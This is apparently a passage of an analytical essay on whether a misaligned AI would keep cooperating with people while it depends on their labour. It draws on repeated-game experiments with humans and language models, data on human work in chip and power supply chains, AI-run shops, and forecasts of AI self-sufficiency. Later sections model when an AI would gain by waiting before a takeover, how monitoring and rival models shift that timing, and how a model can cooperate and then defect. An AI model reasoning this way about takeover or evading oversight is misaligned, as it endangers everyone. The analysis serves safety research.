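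In all the historical cases, the stronger party was also made up of people. They needed food and soldiers, and some of them cared about those they ruled. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s after decades of campaigning by people who thought it was wrong, even though, according to many historians, many of its plantations were still profitable. A completely misaligned AI would have no such campaigners among its own kind, so human history may be too hopeful a guide. However, people are building the AI systems they might come to depend on and can still change them, whereas horses had no say in the design of the tractor and the villages in Basile did not train the FDLR.

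## Laboratory games that vary how long cooperation lasts

Armed groups in eastern Congo looted more when their horizon shortened, but history rarely changes a ruler's horizon and leaves everything else alone. In a laboratory, researchers can set the horizon themselves by telling two players how likely their game is to continue. Most of these experiments use a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time, round after round, whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version they earn these points each round:

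| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 each | Player 0, partner 5 |
| Player defects | Player 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

Two self-interested players who meet only once both defect, as in Salib and Goldstein's game between people and AI. In this laboratory game, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

### When cooperation can last

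Repeating the game doesn't help sustain cooperation if both players know when it will end, because they then have a reason to defect from the start. Economists call this reasoning backward induction. A foreseeable end to trade would undermine Salib and Goldstein's legal proposal in the same way.

If the game ends at random, there is no known last round to reason back from. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, and that both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect 3/(1 − δ) points in total. One who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

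3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. For other payoffs the threshold is

(temptation − reward) ÷ (temptation − punishment),

where temptation is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator (5 here), reward is the payoff when both cooperate (3) and punishment is the payoff when both defect (1). This has the same form as Thompson's condition for an AI to tax people instead of seizing everything. The chance that the game continues simply takes the place of patience.

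Cooperation can last above the threshold, but it may never start. If two players each expect the other to defect, both will defect, however long the game is likely to be.

### How people respond

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó tested the theory on 390 students in Los Angeles, who played for money. In half the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game went on. In the other half, the players knew the number of rounds in advance. A game with a three-in-four chance of continuing lasts four rounds on average, so Dal Bó compared it with games of exactly four rounds.

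| Share of players cooperating | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ending, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

In round one, both groups could expect the same number of rounds, so the gap between them must come from how the game would end, not its length. By round four, players with a fixed ending cooperated about as rarely as people who played only once. Backward induction predicts no cooperation at all in the fixed games, but players moved towards that prediction only with practice.

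Dal Bó also tested two sets of payoffs, with thresholds of about 0.54 and 0.45, at a continuation probability of 0.5. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds when this probability was just below the threshold and in 19 per cent when it was just above. The theory therefore correctly predicted which payoffs would produce more cooperation, even though the thresholds were close together. But even at a continuation probability of 0.75, well above both thresholds, both players cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds.

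Experience makes people much more sensitive to the horizon. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. They estimated how many people would cooperate in the first round of a game, for one typical set of payoffs:

| Games already played | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
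|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| 6 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 14 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners play almost the same way whether the game is likely to be short or long. People would probably have only one long relationship with a powerful AI, so the top row may describe them better than the bottom one. An AI, however, might be able to rehearse the relationship many times in simulation.

### Language models and the chance of another round

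Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which language models played against one another and against simple programmed strategies. They used the payoffs in the first table, told the models the chance that a match would end after each round, and instructed them to maximise their total score. With these payoffs, cooperation can last only if that chance is at most 50 per cent.

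| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did the opposite. The tournaments also let high-scoring players multiply. When matches were likely to end right away, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16 and GPT-4o mini died out. Selection favoured the model that stopped cooperating when further rounds were unlikely. Each tournament ran only once, so the smaller differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

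The models explained every move. In a sample from the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending, 146 of Gemini's 148 explanations mentioned how long the game might last, as did 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. In one of those three, GPT-4o mini cited the 75 per cent figure but still cooperated, on the grounds that this might build trust if the game went on. In the 25 per cent tournament, Gemini cooperated 63 per cent of the time when its explanation mentioned the game's likely length and 82 per cent when it didn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning shaped the moves. That seems likely for Gemini, though a model already inclined to defect might also cite the likely ending to justify its move.

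Other models have responded less to how long the game is likely to last. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that GPT-4 rarely forgave a partner who had defected once, and that changing the chance of another round did not affect its behavior. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), models played against one another, human-like strategies and real people. They did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination.

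*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. When told to maximise their own points in a single round, all except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. When the game continued with the same partner, they mostly cooperated. Their average scores imply cooperation rates of about 86, 77 and 84 per cent when the chance of another round was 70, 80 and 90 per cent respectively.

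The models may still have considered the future despite this flat pattern, because the threshold with the payoffs in *CoopEval* is 50 per cent, so cooperation could last in all three versions. The larger contrast, between one round and many, fits the theory well. The models usually justified their choices by their own gain or by what a rational partner would do, and rarely by fairness, so they are a reasonable stand-in for an AI that cooperates only for its own benefit.

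Making the game longer does not always help, either. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) used a similar game to test trust and varied its expected length from about 3 rounds to 20. Most models scored best at around 13 rounds, when cooperation was also close to its highest. Beyond that, extra rounds helped some models and hurt others.

Keeping the same partner mattered more than the exact horizon. Across four kinds of game, Tewolde and colleagues measured how far the models got from the result of universal defection (0 per cent) to that of universal cooperation (100 per cent):

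| Arrangement | Progress towards full cooperation |
|---|---|
| One round only | 7% |
| Many rounds, same partner | 59% |
| Many rounds, new partners whose past moves are visible | 32% |
| One round, with a contract that the game enforces | 80% |

The figure fell from 32 to 23 per cent when the models were given a longer history of their new partners, including how those partners' earlier partners had behaved. This is discouraging for arrangements that rely on an AI's reputation among people who deal with it only once. Contracts worked best, but the game made the agreed payments automatically, and no player could grow strong enough to ignore them.

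Some smaller models do not cooperate more when they keep the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people with five small open models. People cooperated more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, while the models as a group cooperated slightly less when the partner was fixed.

### What models do in the last round

A known last round is the closest laboratory equivalent of the moment when an AI stops needing people, because defecting no longer has any consequences. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told 25 models from seven developers that they would play exactly ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. People in such experiments typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the final round.

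| Model | Earlier rounds | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Nearly always cooperated in round 1, then less often | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round 1, and above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% throughout | Below 3% |

Gemini's explanations referred to trust and reputation for nine rounds, then to strategy and defection in the tenth, while Claude's explanations mentioned fairness and mutual benefit to the end. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that Claude may not have applied backward induction. Claude cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5 per cent of the time after its partner had defected, so much of the decline in its cooperation over the ten rounds was probably retaliation.

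Gemini's behaviour illustrates the horizon objection on a small scale. An observer who saw only its moves in the first nine rounds would have had little reason to expect the complete switch in the tenth. People who watched an AI cooperate while it still needed them would have the same difficulty predicting what it would do later.

These results are less certain than the table makes them look. The most advanced models played against programmed strategies instead of one another, and they played only one match for each combination of game and opponent. The instructions may also greatly affect how much a model cooperates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always defected in the single-round games in *CoopEval*, which told it to maximise its own points, yet it was among the most cooperative models in Affonso's repeated games.

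A developer's next model may also behave quite differently. Among the smallest OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent over four generations. Even a reliable finding about how one model behaves in the last round would therefore be little evidence of how its successor will behave.

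Hiding the number of rounds seems to prevent cooperation from collapsing at the end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game had 15 rounds, but nothing in the prompts indicated this. The models kept cooperating 89 to 95 per cent of the time through round 15. They could also send each other messages, which may have helped. An AI that was developing its own replacements for human workers would know much more than these models did about when cooperation would end.

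### People who exploit cooperative machines

People could also end the cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos describe earlier experiments in which people expected an AI partner to cooperate as much as a human one, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Psychologists call this lower cooperation the "machine penalty".

In their own experiment, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an 80 per cent chance of another round. Most played against GPT-5.2 and the rest against another person. The 80 per cent chance was well above the 35 per cent threshold set by the payoffs, so cooperation could easily last.

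| Partner and communication | How often people cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, one chat before the game | 84% |
| AI, a chat before every round | 85% |

GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in about nine games out of ten or more. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. Without chat, the strategy that best fit about 40 per cent of the people was to defect in every round, whatever the AI did. GPT-5.2 punished defection for longer than people did, so a breakdown that a person started could last.

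With a single conversation, almost no one defected constantly. When people chatted before every round, those paired with the AI cooperated about 8 percentage points more than those paired with a human, although by the last few games the gap was small enough to be chance. Anwar and Georgalos think one conversation was enough because the AI was predictable and kept to the rule it had stated.

A less honest AI could exploit the same trust. Among people who could chat before every round, about 40 per cent appeared to cooperate with the AI unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent of those with a human partner. The estimate is rough, because unconditional cooperators look the same as reciprocators when the partner hardly ever defects. People also carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. An AI that noticed this would risk less by defecting, even with many rounds left.

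The experiment did not vary how long cooperation lasted, so it cannot show whether people would treat an AI worse as they came to need it less.

### Stakes, memory and replacement

The participants earned about £15 on average, and the models earned points that they could not use. A model may therefore be imitating a sensible player instead of pursuing a goal of its own. An AI with a use for chips or power might care far more about the last round than any of these models did.

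The models were also trained on text about the game. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models performed best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that the game is over-represented in the training data. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that unpredictable endings make memorised tactics less useful. But the rule for how the chance of another round should affect a player's choice is also in textbooks, so Gemini could have learned it there. It might not apply that rule when the same problem arises in a dispute over electricity supplies.

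A more important omission is any way for one player to replace the other. If a player could buy a machine to replace its partner, a higher chance of another round might end the cooperation instead of protecting it, because the machine would have more time to pay for itself. The ruling AI in Thompson's model would face the same choice if it could build robots.

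## How much AI depends on people today

No machine yet on sale could replace all the people an AI relies on. Software already makes many of the routine decisions in power grids, data centres and chip factories. People there mostly do manual work, deal with unusual faults and work in hard-to-reach places.

| Stage | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Balance supply and demand from second to second | Refuel and repair power stations, replace transformers, mend lines |
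| Cooling | Adjust pumps, fans and chillers | Fix leaks, clean filters, treat water |
| Server repairs | Detect faults and restart interrupted work | Replace failed cards, cables and power supplies |
| Chip factories | Carry wafers between tools and run each step | Maintain the tools and work out why chips come out faulty |
| Mines | Drive trucks and drills at some large sites | Blast rock, repair vehicles, dig by hand at small sites |
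| Transport | Hold a ship's course, drive some lorries | Crew ships, handle awkward cargo, repair engines |

An AI that only wanted to keep existing computers running for a year or two would mainly need electricity, cooling and repairs. To replace worn-out chips or add new ones, it would also need factories, mines and ships.

### Power, cooling and repairs

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Employment 2025* counted about 76 million energy workers worldwide in 2024. More than half of the roughly 700 companies, unions and training bodies in its survey reported serious hiring problems. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year between 2024 and 2034, many of them to replace people who retire or change jobs.

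Data centres use less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity, so most energy workers serve other customers. But an AI could not keep only 2 per cent of these workers, because a power line needs the same repairs after a storm whether it supplies a city or a single data centre.

Cooling is easier to automate, though repairs such as fixing a burst pipe still need a technician. Since 2018 Google has let an AI system control the cooling in some of its data centres, with human operators supervising.

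Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an unusually detailed record of hardware faults. Meta trained a model on up to 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Software handled all but three without significant manual intervention. But software can only work around a dead chip, and a person has to replace it on site. Faulty GPUs or their memory caused roughly 200 of the interruptions, equivalent to about 8 per cent of the chips a year.

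### Chips, mines and ships

In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng argues that chip factories will keep even a superintelligent AI dependent on people for at least 10 to 20 years. The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, using parts from more than 5,000 suppliers. A factory that uses these machines costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. ASML employs more than 40,000 people, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, employs more than 80,000.

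Much of their know-how is unwritten, as Lee pointed out. When TSMC opened a factory in Arizona, it sent American engineers to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of training, according to dnhkng. The post also compares TSMC with Samsung, which buys the same ASML machines. Only about half the chips from Samsung's most advanced 2025 process reportedly work, against more than 90 per cent for TSMC. But Samsung had switched to a new transistor design for those chips and TSMC had not, so the gap is weaker evidence of unwritten know-how than it would otherwise be. Skilled workers are also scarce. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecast in 2023 that the American chip industry would be short of about 67,000 technicians, engineers and computer scientists by 2030.

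The estimate of 10 to 20 years is based on how fast human companies have worked. ASML took 17 years to develop its machines, but it had to invent them, whereas an AI would only have to copy them.

dnhkng makes a less familiar point about the rest of the economy. A chip factory breaks even at around 70 per cent of capacity, and its chemical suppliers also sell to makers of cars, phones and medical devices. If mass unemployment ruined those markets, some suppliers would close, and no amount of money from AI companies could buy chemicals from a firm that no longer existed. If this is right, an AI would need prosperous consumers as well as engineers. The obvious reply is that AI companies could see the danger coming and pay suppliers to stay open. The post doubts that competitors would share the bill, though a single AI that controlled the money would not have that problem.

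Raw materials come from a few places. According to the same post, China mines 60 to 70 per cent of the world's rare earths and processes 85 to 90 per cent, and Ukraine supplied about half the neon for chipmaking before 2022. Some mining is highly automated. Rio Tinto supervises driverless trucks in Western Australia from a control room in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, but mechanics still work at the mines. At the other extreme, Congolese carriers bring out coltan on foot. Manufacturers use the tantalum it contains in capacitors.

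Shipping relied on about 1.9 million seafarers in 2021, according to the International Chamber of Shipping and the trade association BIMCO. They expected a shortage of nearly 90,000 officers by 2026. On land, the company Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without drivers in 2025.

None of these headcounts measures how much output an AI would lose without people. A chip factory might stop within days without a few dozen specialists but keep running after losing far more office staff. Cotra and Lee's guess that AI needs tens of millions of people is a judgement about which jobs matter, so adding up payrolls would not test it.

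### What the labour share leaves out

Wages might be a simpler measure of this dependence. Employee pay and benefits made up roughly half of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Estimates nearer 60 per cent usually also count part of what self-employed people earn.

The labour share measures how much of national income goes to workers, and it can understate how much the economy depends on them. Suppose the workers who keep the power grid running earn 1 per cent of national income. If they all left, the economy would lose far more than 1 per cent of its output. The labour share can also overstate this dependence. In Restrepo's model, people can earn a decent wage for work that machines could easily take over.

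The figure also covers the wrong workers, since it includes American hairdressers and leaves out chip engineers in Taiwan. And it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher rents or weaker competition between companies.

### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people for errands such as inspecting a shop or collecting a package. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as email or a web browser.) In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. About a third were posted through channels meant for software, though people can use those channels too. Some accounts looked like real agents, including one that asked for an urgent delivery.

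Few people seem to have done any work. Workers had filled only 295 of the 12,049 places in the listings. The number of places was so high because some listings were for hundreds of people to do the same social-media task. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. One of the researchers followed an Instagram account for a listing and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes how a reporter also earned nothing.

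By the end of May the site had more listings, but apparently still few from agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 paid tasks, all but one on RentAHuman. Just under half required someone to act in the physical world, and 404 were marked "cancelled". Of the 779, 676 were labelled as coming from humans and 72 as coming from agents or bots. The true number from agents could be higher, since in February the site had labelled nearly every listing as human, including all those that arrived through software channels.

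Two of RentAHuman's competitors were almost empty in May. When checked in August, one had four listings and the other had none. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends repeating such measurements on other platforms and over time before generalising from them. For now, RentAHuman is good evidence that an agent can advertise for human labour, but not that many agents rely on it.

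The tasks attract many applicants. In December RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 worker profiles, about a thousand for every task that YeckehZaare had found in May, and half of the February listings had at least 29 applications. If agents did come to depend on errands like these, other applicants could easily undercut the people doing them. In Mohseni's model, workers who can be undercut end up with little more than they would have without a deal.

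### Shops with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI by letting it run small businesses, has given an agent a permanent staff. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. The company gave Luna $100,000 and took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, interviewed about 20 people by phone or video and hired two, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. People signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

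Luna was a lenient boss. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged training but forgot the attendance policy it had written. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people then reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that in July another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue". This is weak evidence about how a misaligned AI would treat its workers, because Anthropic trains Claude to be considerate and Andon Labs would have stepped in if Luna had done anything illegal or unethical.

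By September the $100,000 had fallen to about $60,000. One clerk, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), felt he was almost running the shop himself alongside an AI with a checklist. But the staff also depended on Luna. The Next Web reports that when Luna went offline during a visit in June, the employee on duty could not sell anything because nobody had authorised staff to take payment. An AI could make people depend on it in the same way, by leaving them without permission to do things they could easily do.

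Andon Labs' café in Stockholm did worse. Its AI manager, Mona, made more than $5,700 in sales in the first few weeks, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). But Mona lost 93.8 per cent of the café's starting budget of 300,000 kronor in under three months. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona booked a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday without arranging for anyone to let the driver in.

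AI agents have quickly become better at running simpler businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help. By the end of that year, leading models were running a vending machine profitably, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French article about the company's platform for AI-run businesses. The shop and the café initially lost money because of rent and wages. A profit-seeking agent therefore has the same reason as any employer to replace staff with machines, though it cannot yet do so in a café. Co-founder Lukas Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers (Fortune, 2026), but they still employ people for physical work.

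The shop and café are demonstrations, and their founders did not expect the shop to make money. In ordinary use, AI depends on people who do not work for it. Human-run companies employ the technicians in data centres and the engineers in chip factories, and customers pay for both. A misaligned AI could benefit from this work without hiring anybody.

### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

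A post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone now would also destroy itself. The post, also published as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" means transformative AI), responds to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everybody on Earth falls dead within the same second. Power stations would soon stop without their staff. GPUs would wear out after about five to seven years, and the engineers who knew how to make new ones would be dead.

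An AI might believe it could do all these jobs itself, but it could not be sure without trying them. If rebuilding required 100 separate skills and the AI had a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance that all of them would work first time would be only about 37 per cent. The AI could practise beforehand, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI learning to run a power grid or a chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. It might instead force or persuade engineers to help, but it would need many people in many countries to cooperate.

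The argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. AI Impacts accepts this, but adds that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power. The argument also covers only sudden extinction, and Ngo points out that an AI could replace people gradually.

Critics think the AI would have more time to learn than this suggests. Solar panels can work for about 30 years, and GPUs might last for decades with good cooling and light use. If chips failed at the rate seen in Meta's training run and none were repaired or replaced, about half would still work after eight years and a fifth after twenty. Most chips could therefore fail within a decade and still leave enough to run a smaller AI population. That population could retry the steps that went wrong, which would greatly improve on the 37 per cent.

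Defenders of the argument reply that the grid would collapse within days. How much this matters depends on how much computing the AI needs. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts. Solar panels average perhaps a fifth of their peak output, so the server would need batteries and around 50 kilowatts of panels, roughly as many as eight houses have on their roofs. An AI that could work with a few such servers might not need a grid, but one that needed a whole data centre would have great difficulty running without one.

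The new supply chain might also be much simpler than the present one, which companies have designed to make chips cheaply. Electron beams can draw even finer patterns than ASML's machines, using far simpler equipment, but they are too slow to compete commercially. An AI that didn't have to sell chips could make up for this by running warehouses full of slow machines. It would still need very pure silicon, specialised chemicals and some way of etching the patterns, so even a simpler supply chain might include thousands of different products.

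The most damaging reply is that an AI could act before it was self-sufficient, if it were confident enough that it could become so before its existing hardware ran out. Its reason to keep people alive could then disappear years before it had a working chip factory of its own. A commenter under the AI Impacts post accepts that an AI would need people for some time, but complains that the post lists the AI's problems without trying to solve them as the AI would. The complaint seems fair. Given these replies, acting early would be risky for the AI but not certain to destroy it, though poor odds would still deter an AI that could wait.

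### Acting early or waiting

Waiting is also risky for the AI, because people might discover its goals and shut it down, or its developer might replace it with a newer model. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival.

Suppose that an AI wants to act at the moment that gives it the best overall chance of both surviving until then and rebuilding afterwards. It gains by waiting another year if

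(1 − yearly risk of being stopped or overtaken) × next year's chance of rebuilding > this year's chance of rebuilding.

With invented figures for how its chance of rebuilding might grow as robots improve, its overall chance of success would be:

| Years it waits | Chance it could rebuild | Overall chance if the yearly risk is 2% | If 10% | If 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 18% | 14% |
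| 2 | 45% | 43% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 70% | 66% | 51% | 24% |
| 4 | 85% | 78% | 56% | 20% |
| 5 | 92% | 83% | 54% | 15% |
| 6 | 95% | 84% | 50% | 11% |

If the chance of rebuilding then stays at 95 per cent, the AI does best to wait six years when the yearly risk is 2 per cent, four years when it is 10 per cent and three years when it is 30 per cent. Even at the highest risk, the AI waits because its prospects are improving so fast. But when it acts after three years, it still has a 30 per cent chance of failing to rebuild, in which case both sides lose everything.

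An AI whose prospects were improving slowly would have less reason to wait. If its chance of rebuilding were 50 per cent this year and 52 per cent next year, a yearly risk of 4 per cent would be enough to make it act now.

These figures leave out what the AI could gain by remaining peaceful. Suppose permanent cooperation would be worth 30 per cent as much to it as a successful takeover, after allowing for the risk of being shut down. The AI facing a 30 per cent yearly risk would then never attempt a takeover, since its best chance of success is 24 per cent. The AIs facing lower risks would still attempt one, unless people could offer them more. An AI worried mainly about rivals might also do better by helping people prevent anyone from building another AI than by killing everyone, since it would keep the workforce it needs.

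Stricter monitoring makes waiting more dangerous for the AI, so it could lead the AI to attack sooner, though it would also make the attack less likely to succeed. Competition between AI developers also shortens the wait, even if nobody suspects the AI, because each new model is a possible rival.

People also affect how quickly the chance of rebuilding grows. AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI that practises running a supply chain, but companies are automating mines, lorries and factories for ordinary commercial reasons. Observer reports that Petersson said on a podcast that Andon Labs wants "to automate everything, every part of the organization". If other companies succeed in automating every part of power stations and chip plants, an AI could learn from their results whether machines can manage without people, without running a suspicious test of its own.

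## Forecasts of when AI could do without people

A misaligned AI that expects to need people for fifty years has much more reason to look after human society than one that expects to need them for five. Recent forecasts of when machines could manage without people cover that whole range, and some include the possibility that they never will.

### What self-sufficiency requires

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence, a term so vague that people already disagree about whether current systems qualify. An AI population is self-sufficient under her definition if it could keep copying itself after all humans died. That population includes the chips the AIs run on, the industries that make and power those chips, and the robots that keep those industries going.

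The AIs would need constant repairs just to stay switched on. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. After that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science far beyond what people know.

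An AI could be clever enough for all this and still not be self-sufficient. Suppose it could direct robots to rebuild a power station, but electricity companies still employed people to do that work. If everyone died, the AI might not be able to build the robots before the grid failed. Cotra likes this feature of the definition because it means forecasters have to say how quickly industry will adopt what AI makes possible. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to automate, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. That seems plausible for chip designers, but less so for electricity grids, which have many owners and strict rules.

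Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She also expected a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd tasks, and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace. An AI deciding whether it could survive without them would face the same uncertainty.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds on the path to full automation, which apply to any sector of the economy. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce at least some output without people. Farming has not reached it, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle if nobody could work on farms. A sector reaches "parity" when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would.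 It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output, as it already does in chess.

These thresholds can be far apart. The table gives invented figures for an industry's yearly output as its machines improve.

| Stage | People and machines together | Machines alone | People alone | Lost without people | Lost without machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
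| Adequacy | 200 | 10 | 20 | 95% | 90% |
| Just past parity | 400 | 40 | 20 | 90% | 95% |
| Near supremacy | 1,000 | 900 | 20 | 10% | 98% |
| Supremacy | 2,000 | 2,020 | 20 | none | 99% |

An AI no longer needs people at adequacy, but removing them then would cut its output by 95 per cent. The amount people add grows for a while, from 100 before adequacy to 190 at adequacy and 360 just past parity, because better machines make human help more productive. An AI could therefore be self-sufficient for years and still have a strong economic reason to keep people working.

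However, once the AI reaches adequacy, killing everyone would no longer eventually destroy it too, because it could start again from an output of 10 and grow. If output doubled every year with or without people, removing them at that point would set the AI back a little over four years. A patient AI might accept that delay if it thought people were likely to shut it down.

Cotra thought AI research was already very close to adequacy and might even have reached it, since no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. She expected parity in research a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need. Automating AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

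Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about software engineering (SWE), gives her median dates for parity as early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 in AI production. The post's own dates are early 2031 for research and late 2034 for production, but its production milestone is harder to reach because it also covers everything needed to win wars.

Parity cannot come before adequacy, because if removing people stopped production completely, removing the machines could not be worse. Cotra's production date therefore implies that machines could just about run the chip and power industries alone by mid-2032, sooner than the even-odds forecast she gave Lee of self-sufficiency in ten years. The difference gives a fair idea of how rough these dates are. Redwood Research's author mentions changing the estimates a moderate amount in the previous week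 alone.

The wait between the milestones may also be shorter than the two and a half years between Cotra's medians. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up, which pushes the later median further back. If research parity came early, production parity would probably follow in less than two and a half years.

### Cotra and Lee on robots

Cotra and Lee began their 2026 debate with very different forecasts for self-sufficient AI. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, and he gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never arriving.

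Lee's main reason is that robots have repeatedly taken longer than he expected. Six years earlier he wrote about Starship, whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no technical breakthrough. He suspects that repairs cost too much for a business with thin margins. Waymo's driverless taxis work well but will still take years to spread. Once somebody builds a robot with all the physical abilities of a person, Lee expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

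Cotra replied that companies already make humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands. Those robots are not very useful, and she thinks their software limits them more than their bodies do. If she is right, a better AI could put the existing robots to work, and the delay would depend on how many more it needed.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too, especially their hands. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. According to a summary by the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot. Collier also mentioned the reply that robots may not need to copy people. Self-driving cars make up for inferior vision with radar and lasers, and a robot's hand might combine pressure sensors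 with infrared.

Lee conceded that hands might matter less if robots were cheap and reliable. People could redesign machines, for example with bigger knobs, so that clumsy robots could do most tasks. His point about repairs therefore matters more than his point about hands. A human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is uneconomic however well it moves.

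Some arithmetic shows how much durability matters. The number of robots in service settles at yearly production multiplied by average working life. If an AI needed 30 million robots to replace the people it relies on, and nobody repaired them, factories would have to make this many:

| Average working life | Robots needed each year |
|---|---|
| One week | 1.6 billion |
| One year | 30 million |
| Ten years | 3 million |

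Robots that worked around the clock could each replace several people, so the true numbers might be a few times lower, but a factor of four matters much less than the difference between a week and ten years.

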